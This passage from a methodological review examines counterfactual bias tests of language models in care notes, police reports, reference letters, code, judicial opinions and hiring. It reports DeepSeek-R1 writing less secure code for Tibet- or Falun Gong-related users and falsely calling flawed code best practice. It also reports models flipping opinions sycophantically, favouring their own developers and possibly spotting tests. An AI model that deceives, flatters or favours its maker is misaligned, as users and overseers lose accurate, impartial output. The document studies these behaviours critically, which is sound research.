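The strongest objection to the Gemma result is that Rickman's test of the theme counts treats every word as separate evidence, although words about health occur in clusters. A summary that mentions dementia will probably mention memory too, and each note produced six summaries for each gender. If this clustering made the variance of the counts four times what the test assumes, the p-value for mental health terms would rise from 0.001 to about 0.10. But using the same notes for both genders reduces the uncertainty, so its true size is hard to judge.

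The evidence for the difference in style is much stronger. The gap for "text" is far too large to be due to chance under any plausible degree of clustering, and for single words Rickman also required a significant result in a regression that accounts for the note. He then repeated the study with about 400 invented care notes. Gemma again mentioned health more often for men and used words such as "text" and "describe" more often for women.

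The style may explain part of the difference in content. Five of the six settings capped the length of the summary. If the first dozen words of Gemma's summary introduce what the text describes, fewer words are left for details such as the chest infection. A tester could check this by telling the model not to mention the text and counting the health terms again.

A paraphrase baseline would help to interpret the size of these effects. Changing the gender alters a title or pronoun in nearly every sentence. The tester could make as many harmless changes, for example by replacing "Smith" with "Jones" throughout, and count how many health terms appear or disappear. The effects of such changes may cancel out over 617 notes, but if changing the surname also moved the count by 5%, the difference in health terms would be weak evidence that gender had an effect.

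Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are more than two years old, and both are far smaller than today's leading models. The results also differ by task. Rickman mentions another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. So a council can't infer from Rickman's study that Meta's models are fair or that Google's are biased. It could, however, run the published code on the model it plans to buy.

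### Axon's test of police reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, a product that writes police reports. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, a language model drafts the report from the transcript, and the officer edits and signs it. According to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo when the product launched in April 2024.

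Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes a counterfactual test with 382 sample reports. Axon changed one word in each transcript, the suspect's race, for instance where a witness describes a purse thief with a medium build and short, dark hair. The five possible values were Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and a neutral label that served as the control. Axon compared the drafts on three measures:

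- consistency, meaning that the draft agreed with the transcript
- completeness, meaning that it contained all the relevant facts
- the number of incriminating words about the suspect, such as "fled" instead of "left"

None of the three differed significantly between the groups.

One strength of the design is that changing a single word isolates one cue about as well as any edit can, so the test answers a well-defined question about that cue, even though no edit can change race alone. Another is that Axon tested its product as a whole, including a setting it describes as "turning off creativity", presumably a low temperature.

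A second test used transcripts that didn't mention race. Axon took the suspect's race from the report's form fields, compared the drafts on the same measures, and again found no significant difference. This was not a counterfactual test, because the groups contained different incidents, and one group may have included more violent crimes than another.

### What a vendor's null result supports

Axon published no effect sizes or confidence intervals for either test, so a police chief can't tell how large a difference the tests might have missed. Suppose that 10% of drafts about white suspects and 14% of drafts about Black suspects omit a relevant fact. That would mean 40 more incomplete drafts per 1,000 drafts about Black suspects. With 382 drafts in each group, and the groups treated as independent, a test has only about a 40% chance of finding this difference significant. Comparing each draft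 with its counterpart could raise that chance, while correcting for several groups and measures would lower it.

A confidence interval would make the result much more useful. If the difference in omissions lay between −1 and +2 percentage points, Axon could fairly claim that race has little influence on completeness. An interval from −2 to +9 points would also count as "no significant difference", but would be compatible with a serious problem. To show that a factor hardly matters, a company can run an *equivalence test*, in which it decides in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then checks that the whole interval stays within that limit.

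In the same announcement, Axon describes a separate study in which 24 experts rated 60 reports written with Draft One and 60 written by officers alone. The Draft One reports scored slightly higher on completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but the sample was too small to confirm a difference. Axon makes the same mistake more openly here, concluding that its product performs as well as officers on all three.

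Axon released a longer report on the quality study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. The company described the race tests in a few sentences of its announcement and promised more detail later. Axon is more confident in its marketing, where its product card describes Draft One as "rigorously evaluated for word choice selection, draft quality and racial bias".

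Axon could also have checked that its count of incriminating words rose when it changed a fact that has to affect the draft, such as whether the suspect hit someone. The control is questionable too, because its label in Axon's list is "Neutral_Race". If the software inserted that label literally, the witness in the control transcripts used a phrase that nobody would say.

The edit also came after transcription, the step where race might matter most. Speech recognition often makes more mistakes with some dialects than with others, and changing a word in a finished transcript can't reveal those mistakes. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, cites customers' reports that Draft One performs worse in loud surroundings and with long interviews. If these conditions are more common in some neighbourhoods, the quality of drafts could differ between groups even though the word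 for race doesn't affect the language model's output.

### Whether outsiders can repeat the test

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported, based on public records and Axon's manuals, that Draft One doesn't save its drafts. The officer copies the text into the report, and the draft disappears when the window closes. A product manager at Axon said this is "by design", because the company doesn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

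Without the drafts, nobody can tell which words in a finished report came from the model or compare two drafts that an officer generated from the same recording. That comparison would be the simplest way to measure sampling noise. The audit logs record that an officer requested a draft but not what the draft contained. Some departments can't list the reports that involved Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, however, found more than 3,000 from a few months because each one contained a disclosure.

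California's legislature was then considering a bill that would require police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. Comparing the two would show what officers change. Testing the effect of race would still require a second draft, generated from a transcript with the person's race changed, and no archive contains such drafts.

A police department could probably produce such drafts itself. According to Axon's product card, officers can type or dictate an account of the incident, and Draft One can write a report from that account alone. A department could enter the same account several times, changing only the word for the suspect's race, and copy each draft before closing the window. An outsider without access to the product can't do this, and sending transcripts directly to OpenAI's model would leave out Axon's instructions, which may affect the result as much as the model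 does.

The ACLU describes a study by outside researchers in which 92 senior officers rated the quality of 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The study didn't vary the suspect's race.

### The first studies of reference letters

Reference letters are much easier to test, because anyone can ask a chatbot for one. In an early study, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write letters for students from prompts that gave little more than a name, an age and a gender. They also gave ChatGPT and an open model, Alpaca, short biographies to work from, as a real user might.

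One of their measures was a word's odds ratio. Suppose "leader" makes up 30 of the 1,030 nouns in the men's letters and 10 of the 1,010 nouns in the women's. The odds are 30/1,000 and 10/1,000, so the ratio is 3, which marks "leader" as typical of men's letters. They also measured how formal, positive and assertive the sentences were.

Wan and colleagues reported significant gender bias in both models. In their opening example, Kelly is a "well-liked member" of the academic community, and Joseph is a "natural leader". They also used a second program to check whether each sentence of a letter followed from the biography. They looked separately at the sentences that didn't, because a model that has to invent details may fall back on stereotypes.

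*What's in a Name* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. The researchers used 100 popular men's names and 100 popular women's names, and requested one letter for each name with each of six prompts. Research assistants opened a new browser session for every letter to resemble ordinary use. A program called LIWC measured the share of words in each of 28 overlapping categories.

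Letters for women contained more words about other people, such as "family" and "friend", with five of the six prompts. They also scored higher on "clout" with five of the six. LIWC calculates clout partly from social words, so the two findings overlap. A high clout score usually indicates a confident, authoritative writer, but Kaplan and colleagues interpret it here as a patronising tone. That interpretation is open to argument, because a critic could also have called it bias if women's letters had scored lower.

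Letters for women used fewer "agentic" words, such as "leader" and "excel", than letters for men when the request was for "an early career award", but more when it was for an "outstanding biological scientist career achievement and innovation award". A short and a long prompt about an award for kind colleagues produced the same reversal. A researcher who had tried only the short prompts would have concluded that ChatGPT presents women as less capable, the opposite of what the long prompts suggest.

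### A hundred letters for James and a hundred for Mary

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how much letters for the same person vary. They requested 100 letters for "James" and 100 for "Mary" with the short career award prompt and compared them on the same categories. The two sets differed in fifteen categories, and Mary's letters were shorter.

Mary's letters contained more agentic words than James's. But with the same prompt, letters for the 100 women's names contained fewer agentic words than letters for the 100 men's names. Comparing only Mary and James therefore gave the wrong answer about women's and men's names in general, even with 100 letters for each.

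The letters date from several days in June 2023, and an update to the service in that time could also have affected the comparison between the two names. When the researchers split James's letters into four batches of 25, the spread of the results differed significantly between batches in 12 of 28 categories. We would expect one or two by chance, although many false alarms at once are more likely because the categories overlap. Mary's letters differed in only four categories.

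### Newer models

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, tested ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025. They wrote 30 detailed requests for letters recommending a medical student for training in orthopaedic surgery, each with one version for Hannah and one for Eric, with matching pronouns. They generated one letter from each version and compared the letters on 32 measures, including most of those from Kaplan's study. Two of the measures counted gendered words and served as positive checks.

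Three of the other 30 measures differed at the usual significance threshold. Hannah's letters contained more personal pronouns (10.5% of words, compared with 9.8%), more auxiliary verbs such as "can", and more words about communication. Mao and colleagues call such differences "nuanced and systematic" but report no correction for running many tests. If gender had no effect, 30 independent tests would give three or more significant results about one time in five. None of the three differences would pass a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below about 0.0017.

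Mao and colleagues then repeated the test with the name "Alex" in both versions, changing only the pronouns. All three differences disappeared, with p-values of about 0.9, but a new one appeared in "prosocial" words such as "loyal", which had been practically equal in the first test. They suggest that a gendered name is a stronger signal than pronouns alone and so affects more kinds of words. That could explain why the three differences disappeared but not why a weaker signal created a new one, so chance is the simpler explanation.

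The differences are small, at about 0.6 communication words and two pronouns in a 310-word letter.

Clout scores give some reason to think that the models have changed. Clout was the most consistent difference in Kaplan and colleagues' letters, and they classify the effect as strong. Based on the variation in Mao's letters, a strong effect there would be at least 7 points on LIWC's scale from 1 to 99. The difference between Hannah and Eric was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +5. However, the newer study used longer prompts and only one pair of names, so we can't attribute the change to the model alone.

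*Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) also found less of the classic stereotype in German CVs written by several families of language models. There was no broad difference between men's and women's CVs in agentic words or in "communal" words, which express warmth and cooperation. The CVs were also about equally long for German and Turkish names.

Word lists may miss some of the remaining differences. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers removed names and pronouns from real letters and trained models to guess each applicant's gender. The best model guessed correctly 68% of the time. After the researchers removed further cues the models relied on, accuracy fell by up to 5.5% but remained better than chance. Real applicants differ in their careers and interests, so this doesn't prove that the writers were biased. The same method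 would be more revealing with letters from a counterfactual test. The applicants would be identical except for gender, so any success in guessing would have to come from differences introduced by the model that wrote the letters, or from clues that the masking missed.

In *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, presented at a conference in April 2026, faculty members guessed the race and gender of fictional students from ChatGPT's letters alone. The summary reports that a detail as small as a last name changed the letters, but gives no figures.

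### Edits, baselines and measures compared

| Study | Edit | Baseline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickman, care summaries | Gender throughout a note of 200–500 words | None for the summaries; a check of the sentiment scorers on the notes | Sentiment, themes and single words |
| Axon, police reports | One word for the suspect's race | A neutral label; no published noise measurement | Consistency, completeness and incriminating words |
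| Kaplan and colleagues, letters | First name in a request of one sentence | Other names of the same gender; repeated letters for two names | 28 word categories |
| Mao and colleagues, letters | First name and pronouns in a detailed request | None; a second test with a neutral name | 32 measures of wording |

None of these studies includes the kind of matched paraphrase that Yang and colleagues recommend. Axon could easily have added one by changing the thief's "medium build" to an "average build". This alters one word in the same sentence, and comparing the drafts would show how much such a change matters when race stays the same.

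Kaplan and colleagues have something close to a baseline in their main test. Every letter has a different name, so they can compare the gap between men's and women's names with the variation among names of the same gender. A gap that stands out from this variation is larger than an arbitrary change of name would explain. Mao and colleagues used only one name for each gender, so they can't make that comparison.

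## What tests found when the requester, beneficiary or instructions were changed

A request may say who is asking, who will use the result, or how the model should reason, besides describing a person. Testers have changed these details in requests for code, career advice and judicial opinions. Others have tested whether models favour the companies that built them, which is the suspicion behind the ministry example.

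### Code for a control system in Tibet

The best-known example is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography, and varied only the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The original version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The altered versions added a user or a purpose, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each of the 50 tasks five times with each of 121 system prompts, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A judge model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

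DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

The two figures may not cover the same flaws. CrowdStrike describes the 19% as "vulnerable code" and the 27.2% as code with "severe vulnerabilities", and doesn't give the score threshold for either. It probably used the same threshold for both, because it calculates the rise from one to the other. If the 19% covers all flaws and the 27.2% only severe ones, the real increase is at least as large as the reported one, because the baseline rate for severe flaws can't be higher than the rate for all flaws.

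In one example, the model had to write code that handles PayPal payments. Given the original prompt, it wrote a secure program. When the prompt said the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the program. The code wasn't valid, but the model claimed it followed PayPal's best practices.

CrowdStrike says that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. But it gives no p-values, and it published the flaw rate for only one altered version, the control system in Tibet.

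### The criticism that CrowdStrike picked the worst case

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter published on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking. He writes that because CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet, readers can only assume those results were less bad.

The numbers give some support to this suspicion. The model wrote only 250 pieces of code under each version of the system prompt. If the baseline rate also comes from 250 pieces, the 95% interval for the rise is about 1 to 16 percentage points, and the p-value of about 0.03 would not be significant after correcting for 120 comparisons. Even if none of the 120 additions had any effect, the highest of their flaw rates could easily be about 25% by chance.

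Part of the rise may also come from the control system. In *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, midian182 relays earlier figures from CrowdStrike's research, published by the Washington Post, in which the flaw rate for industrial control systems was 22.8%. If that figure comes from the same experiment and the prompts named no place, the control system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and Tibet for the other 4.4. With 250 pieces of code in each group, a gap of 4.4 points would arise by chance about one time in four.

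CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle this. Its list contains 13 named organisations, 12 other contexts and nine geopolitical settings, counting "none" as one of the contexts and one of the settings. The total of 121 would fit if the named organisations appeared alone and every other context appeared with every setting, since 13 + 12 × 9 = 121. Tibet would then appear in 12 versions of the system prompt, which would have produced 3,000 pieces of code. Comparing these with the 3,000 produced by prompts that mention no place or group would give the average effect of Tibet on these tasks to within about two points.

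The same data could show whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek. CrowdStrike also ran the tests on Western models and published their baseline rates, but not their rates with the same additions. If those models also wrote worse code for control systems in Tibet, Chinese politics would be an unlikely explanation.

The judge model is a smaller concern. A person scored 85 of the responses, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, which is accurate enough to detect a large effect. But 85 responses are fewer than one per version of the system prompt, too few to determine whether the judge made more mistakes when the code or its comments mentioned Tibet.

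### When the model refuses some of the tasks

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the model without any external filter, so it concludes that the refusals came from the model's training.

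Refusals make the flaw rates hard to compare. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, with a flaw rate of 30%, and half are easy, with a rate of 8%, for an average of 19%. If the model refuses 45% of requests, and every refused task is an easy one, the flaw rate among the rest is 28%. The model would seem to write worse code for Falun Gong even though its code for each task had not changed. A tester can avoid this by comparing only the tasks that the model attempts under both prompts and reporting the refusals separately.

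The largest published effect was in code requested for the militant group Islamic State. According to Tom's Hardware, 42.1% of that code was flawed, and the model refused 61% of the requests. The flaw rate was 19 points above the general figure for control systems, a gap too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance, though some of it could reflect which tasks the model refused.

### CrowdStrike's explanation and its interests

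CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. Those associations could then affect unrelated work. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others.

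The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess it. The Islamic State result fits the idea of negative associations but doesn't support the political part of the explanation, because texts from almost every country describe that group negatively. A better test would compare groups that only the Chinese government objects to with equally unpopular groups that it has no reason to care about.

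CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells security products, and its post warning of a new weakness in AI coding assistants ends with an offer to try them for free. The finding was also politically useful to Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Uren notes that LaHood cited it as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. An insecure program written for a hypothetical user in Tibet is weak evidence for that claim.

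An interest in a result doesn't make it wrong, but it makes an independent replication more valuable, and there doesn't seem to be one. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, but that test also used CrowdStrike's own tasks and judge. Outsiders could run a similar test cheaply, because the model is free to download and CrowdStrike published the wording of its additions, except for the names of most organisations. They would have to write their own 50 tasks.

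### Career advice for younger and older users

In the code test, the prompt identified who would use the program. In the career advice study by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, the prompts given to GPT-4 and Llama identified the person asking, using one of eight descriptions such as "a younger male immigrant professional".

GPT-4's extra hedging toward younger men added very little text. Its answers used 0.77 hedging words per 100 for younger male immigrants and 0.40 for older women born in the US, a difference of roughly one "might" or "could" for every two answers of about 150 words.

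The comparison also attributes to a combination of traits what may come mostly from one of them. Averaging the published rates over the other two factors gives:

| GPT-4's hedging words per 100 words | | |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Younger: 0.68 | Older: 0.48 |
| Gender | Men: 0.61 | Women: 0.54 |
| Origin | Immigrant: 0.60 | US-born: 0.55 |

Age makes about three times as much difference as gender or origin, except for Llama, where it makes almost none. Younger and older people may need different career advice, so a difference by age needs more explanation before anyone calls it unfair.

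The result may also be due to chance. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models, a total of 224 tests. If identity had no effect, about 11 of these would still give a p-value below 0.05. The smallest p-value in their tables is 0.012, and they describe the results as exploratory. Testing the three factors directly would have required far fewer comparisons, each using all 240 of a model's answers.

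### Judicial opinions under different instructions

An instruction about how to reason is supposed to change the draft, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a fault. The tester has to check whether the instruction justifies the change and whether the new conclusion is stable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write opinions as a US Supreme Court justice on two questions. The first was whether the Constitution forbids all bans on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb, and the second was whether universities should lose the right to consider race in admissions. The models had to apply the law as of June 1, 2022, before the Court overturned its precedents on both.

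The prompts specified different methods. A *living constitutionalist* lets the meaning of the Constitution develop over time, while an *originalist* follows what the public understood the text to mean when it was adopted. One version only named originalism. A longer version added that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges may then rely on precedent and moral reasoning. Both models reached the same conclusions:

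| Method in the prompt | Abortion | Race in admissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept the precedent | Kept the precedent |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Kept the precedent | Kept the precedent |
| Originalism, short description | Rejected the precedent | Rejected the precedent |
| Originalism, long description | Kept the precedent | Rejected the precedent |

The last entry is uncertain. It follows the article's table, but according to the article's text, both models kept both precedents under the long description.

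In the abortion opinions, both originalist prompts named the same method, but the longer one led to the opposite conclusion, so a short label leaves a lot open. The models' answer on race is also odd, because most scholars think that considering race is consistent with the original meaning, according to Coan and Surden. They suggest the models may have associated the word "originalism" with conservative politics. A tester could check this by describing the method without naming it.

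Coan and Surden then gave the models standard arguments against each answer and had them rewrite the opinion. Both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. They switched from "yes" to "no" in some abortion opinions and from "no" to "yes" in another, so the counterarguments can't always have been the better ones. Coan and Surden attribute this to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

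However, the follow-up prompt added arguments, presented only one side, and implied that the user was dissatisfied with the first answer, all at once. To separate these influences, the tester could ask for a rewrite without giving any arguments, or give arguments that support the first opinion. The tester could also include the best arguments for both sides in the original prompt and vary their order.

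Coan and Surden ran each prompt once on each model, and they say that they can't generalise strongly from the results. In a single run, a model that writes "yes" in 70% of its opinions may look the same as one that always does. The agreement between the models suggests that their answers are more stable than that, but doesn't prove it. If each model gave its usual answer 80% of the time, two models with the same usual answers would agree on all eight of eight independent questions in fewer than 5% of experiments. But each prompt contained both questions. If the two answers always changed together, the models would have only four independent chances to disagree, and they would agree on all four in 21% of experiments.

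The reversals are stronger evidence. If the eight attempts with a model were independent, eight reversals would make a true reversal rate below about 69% implausible. This evidence applies only to these two questions and to models that their developers have since replaced. A judge who wants to rely on a current model would have to repeat the test with the briefs from the actual case.

### Swapping the company that gains

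A model that drafts rules for its own developer has a more obvious conflict of interest. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their developers by swapping the name of an AI company in several kinds of request. In one, a user considering investing in a company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was their developer, Anthropic. GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini's answers were slightly less favourable when the company was Google.

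The user's investment makes the company relevant, so a model might reasonably consider that company's prospects. Betley and colleagues therefore tried a second question, in which a tweet criticising language models tags a company and the user asks whether any company will reach human-level AI with such models. The tag shouldn't affect the answer, but the two newest Claude Opus models they tested gave answers more favourable to Anthropic.

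Another of their tests, closer to professional work, had coding agents grade a file of texts labelled with the names of different models, although one model had written them all. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to texts labelled as an older Claude model's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent scored the GPT-4o label higher in one of two sets of texts. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

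Betley and colleagues also estimated how many individual answers were biased:

biased share = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here p is the share of favourable answers when the prompt names the model's own developer, and q is the share when it names another company. If those shares are 70% and 50%, the result is 0.20/0.50, or 40%. The formula assumes that each run is either unaffected or certain to give a favourable answer. If the name shifts every answer slightly, the bias is not confined to 40% of them.

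The results are not a ranking of companies, because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find problems in Claude than in other models. A GPT model that shows no bias toward OpenAI may also still favour something else.

In a further test, the researchers named the same two causes in both versions of a prompt but swapped which answers would benefit each. A user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. In one version, an estimate above a certain threshold sends a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate sends it to a bad one. The other version reverses the causes. A model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that favored the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 favored it 58% of the time.

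The ministry's tester could use this design by naming both firms in every memo and switching only which one the new rule would bind. Both prompts would then contain the same words, so the mere presence of a famous name couldn't explain a difference between the drafts, though the firms' size and nationality still could.

### How models discuss their developers' scandals

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used real events instead of swapped names. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models from those companies discuss them, using 25 prompts. Judge models scored how favourable each response was. The researchers registered their main analysis before running it, which made it harder to choose a method afterwards that gave flattering results.

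Finke and Casper's regression adjusts for how positive each model is in general and how bad each scandal is. Suppose a company's models score 0.50 on stories about the company and 0.45 on stories about others, while its competitors' models score 0.40 and 0.42 on the same two groups of stories. The company's partiality is roughly (0.50 − 0.45) − (0.40 − 0.42) = 0.07. A value of 1 would mean that its models are as favourable as possible to their own company and as unfavourable as possible to the others.

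| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The result for Google was null, and its interval excludes a partiality even a tenth as large as the estimate for OpenAI. But the intervals are probably too narrow for new stories, because responses to the same story tend to be similar and the study has few stories about some companies, especially Alibaba and DeepSeek.

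The stories about different companies describe different events, so the design can't isolate the effect of the company's name. A model might defend its developer because it has more information about the background to the story. Finke and Casper found almost the same results when they accounted for how recent each model's training data was, which rules out one version of this explanation. They don't know whether companies trained their models to protect the company, caused the behaviour by accident, or did neither. At all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial, which may be because newer models are fairer or because they are better at detecting a test.

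One of their published responses resembles the ministry's task. A user shared an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether DeepSeek should face more regulation. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered no and called the claim unsubstantiated. The researchers chose this response because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, so it doesn't show what the model typically writes.

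### Changing the model's identity instead of the company's name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* describes another way to test ownership separately from a company's other qualities, which is to tell the model that somebody else built it.

In a 2025 study, researchers used system instructions to tell a model either its true identity or a false one. A version of ChatGPT running GPT-4o averaged a score of 0.94 for preferring GPT to Gemini when told its true identity, and 0.002 when told a false one. The products were the same both times, so their quality and fame can't explain the change.

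The ministry's tester could add a similar line to the system prompt and leave the memo unchanged. If drafts exempted a firm more often when the prompt said that firm had built the model, the claimed ownership would be the likely reason. But a false identity may also lead the model to play a role.

A model may favor one of its developer's products without favoring the company as a whole. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. A tester therefore can't infer from product recommendations how a model would draft a law that binds its developer.

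There is less evidence about states and politicians. CrowdStrike's test is the closest for a state, but it varied groups that the Chinese government dislikes and never asked the model for anything that would benefit that government. For individuals, Uren mentions that xAI's Grok described Elon Musk, who runs the company, as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. A tester could turn this anecdote into a test by asking the same question about other executives of similar age and checking whether Grok rates them as favourably. Any of these tests can miss favouritism that appears only under rare conditions, because the tester may never include those conditions.

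## When a test result holds for real use

Suppose the ministry's tester has used many memos, a paraphrase baseline and blinded lawyers, and naming the rival still lowers the exemption rate by 15 points. This result doesn't yet show whether the ministry's laws will treat the two firms differently, which is what the minister wants to know. Real requests come with more documents than the test memo did, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, the ministry may switch models, and officials edit the drafts. Even if a difference reaches the final law, the ministry may want it.

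### From a short test to a full file

Running hundreds of drafts with a complete file of background papers is expensive, so a tester would like to use a shorter prompt. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, checked how well a short test predicts the result of a long one. The models had to make six decisions about remote work, such as whether a company should call everyone back to the office. The check went like this:

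1. Show the model five posts that favour office work, then have it choose one of three policies. The most office-centred policy scores 0, a hybrid scores 1 and the most remote scores 2.
2. Do the same with five matching posts that favour remote work. The difference between the average scores is the short-test effect.
3. Repeat both steps with 45 posts, none of which appeared in the short test. This gives the full effect.
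4. Count an effect as real if the scores differ by at least 0.20.

Usman fixed these rules before looking at results from three open models, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The short-test and full effects had a rank correlation of 0.855, where 1 would mean that they put the combinations in exactly the same order. These are the counts under the 0.20 rule:

| | Full effect | No full effect |
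|---|---|---|
| Short test found an effect | 9 | 0 |
| Short test found none | 4 | 5 |

All nine combinations with a positive short test had a full effect, but so did four of the nine (44%) with a clean one. The rate across all 18 combinations was 72%, so a clean result was only weak reassurance.

A positive result is more conclusive than a negative one because it needs only one set of conditions in which the factor matters, while a claim of safety covers every condition, including those the test left out. A few posts may not change a decision that dozens would. Three of the four missed effects were in one model, Apertus. For its decision about how to organise teams, the effect grew from 0.05 with five posts to 0.35 with 45. A short test with few runs may also lack the statistical power to detect an effect.

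The nine correct warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the combinations were independent, nine out of nine is compatible with a true success rate of about 66%. The rule also considers only the size of a shift, so one of the nine counted as correct despite having the wrong direction. In that case, the short test shifted LFM2.5's decision about office investment against the posts it had read, and the full test shifted it toward them.

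Usman's separate test of three versions of GPT-5.6 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a stronger reason for caution about short tests. The short tests found shifts of up to 0.75, but with 45 posts, only three of the 18 shifts reached 0.20, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. The 0.20 rule had produced no false alarms for the open models, but here most of the short tests it flagged would have been false alarms. The short tests still ranked the combinations well, with a correlation of 0.951.

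A short test is therefore useful for deciding where to run the full version. Usman recommends running the full version wherever the short test finds an effect, and in a sample of the cases where it doesn't. The evidence comes from artificial posts on a single subject and from multiple-choice decisions, so the same figures may not apply to draft laws.

### Realistic details can bring out a bias

Leaving out the surrounding details can also hide an effect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt left out those details, four open models treated Black and white candidates almost equally, with gaps of about two percentage points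 or less.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B chose to interview Black candidates 11 points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Those gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

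The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates and women, so general sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain this interaction between name and context. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had caused the bias, but it persisted after they removed those statements. The models' written reasoning didn't help explain the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name for 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

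A test can also miss a gap when the model gives nearly everyone the same answer. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost all candidates under the 10% rule, so Karvonen and Marks used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for that part. A tester should check the overall acceptance rate before treating a small gap as a sign of fairness.

Later studies support the warning about context more than they support the size of the gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each model with 24,024 pairs of invented candidates and 6,007 real job advertisements that included the firm's name and location. Most of the newer models also favoured Black candidates, but by at most 3 points. The study's prompts didn't describe the company's culture or include a rule about the top 10%, so its results are compatible with the earlier ones.

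Some biases barely depend on context. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes hiring experiments that found differences of a few percentage points, which persisted when the researchers changed the district from diverse to mostly white, altered the prompts, or removed the interview transcripts. But in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), tiny changes to the prompts from earlier gender bias studies often shifted or reversed the result.

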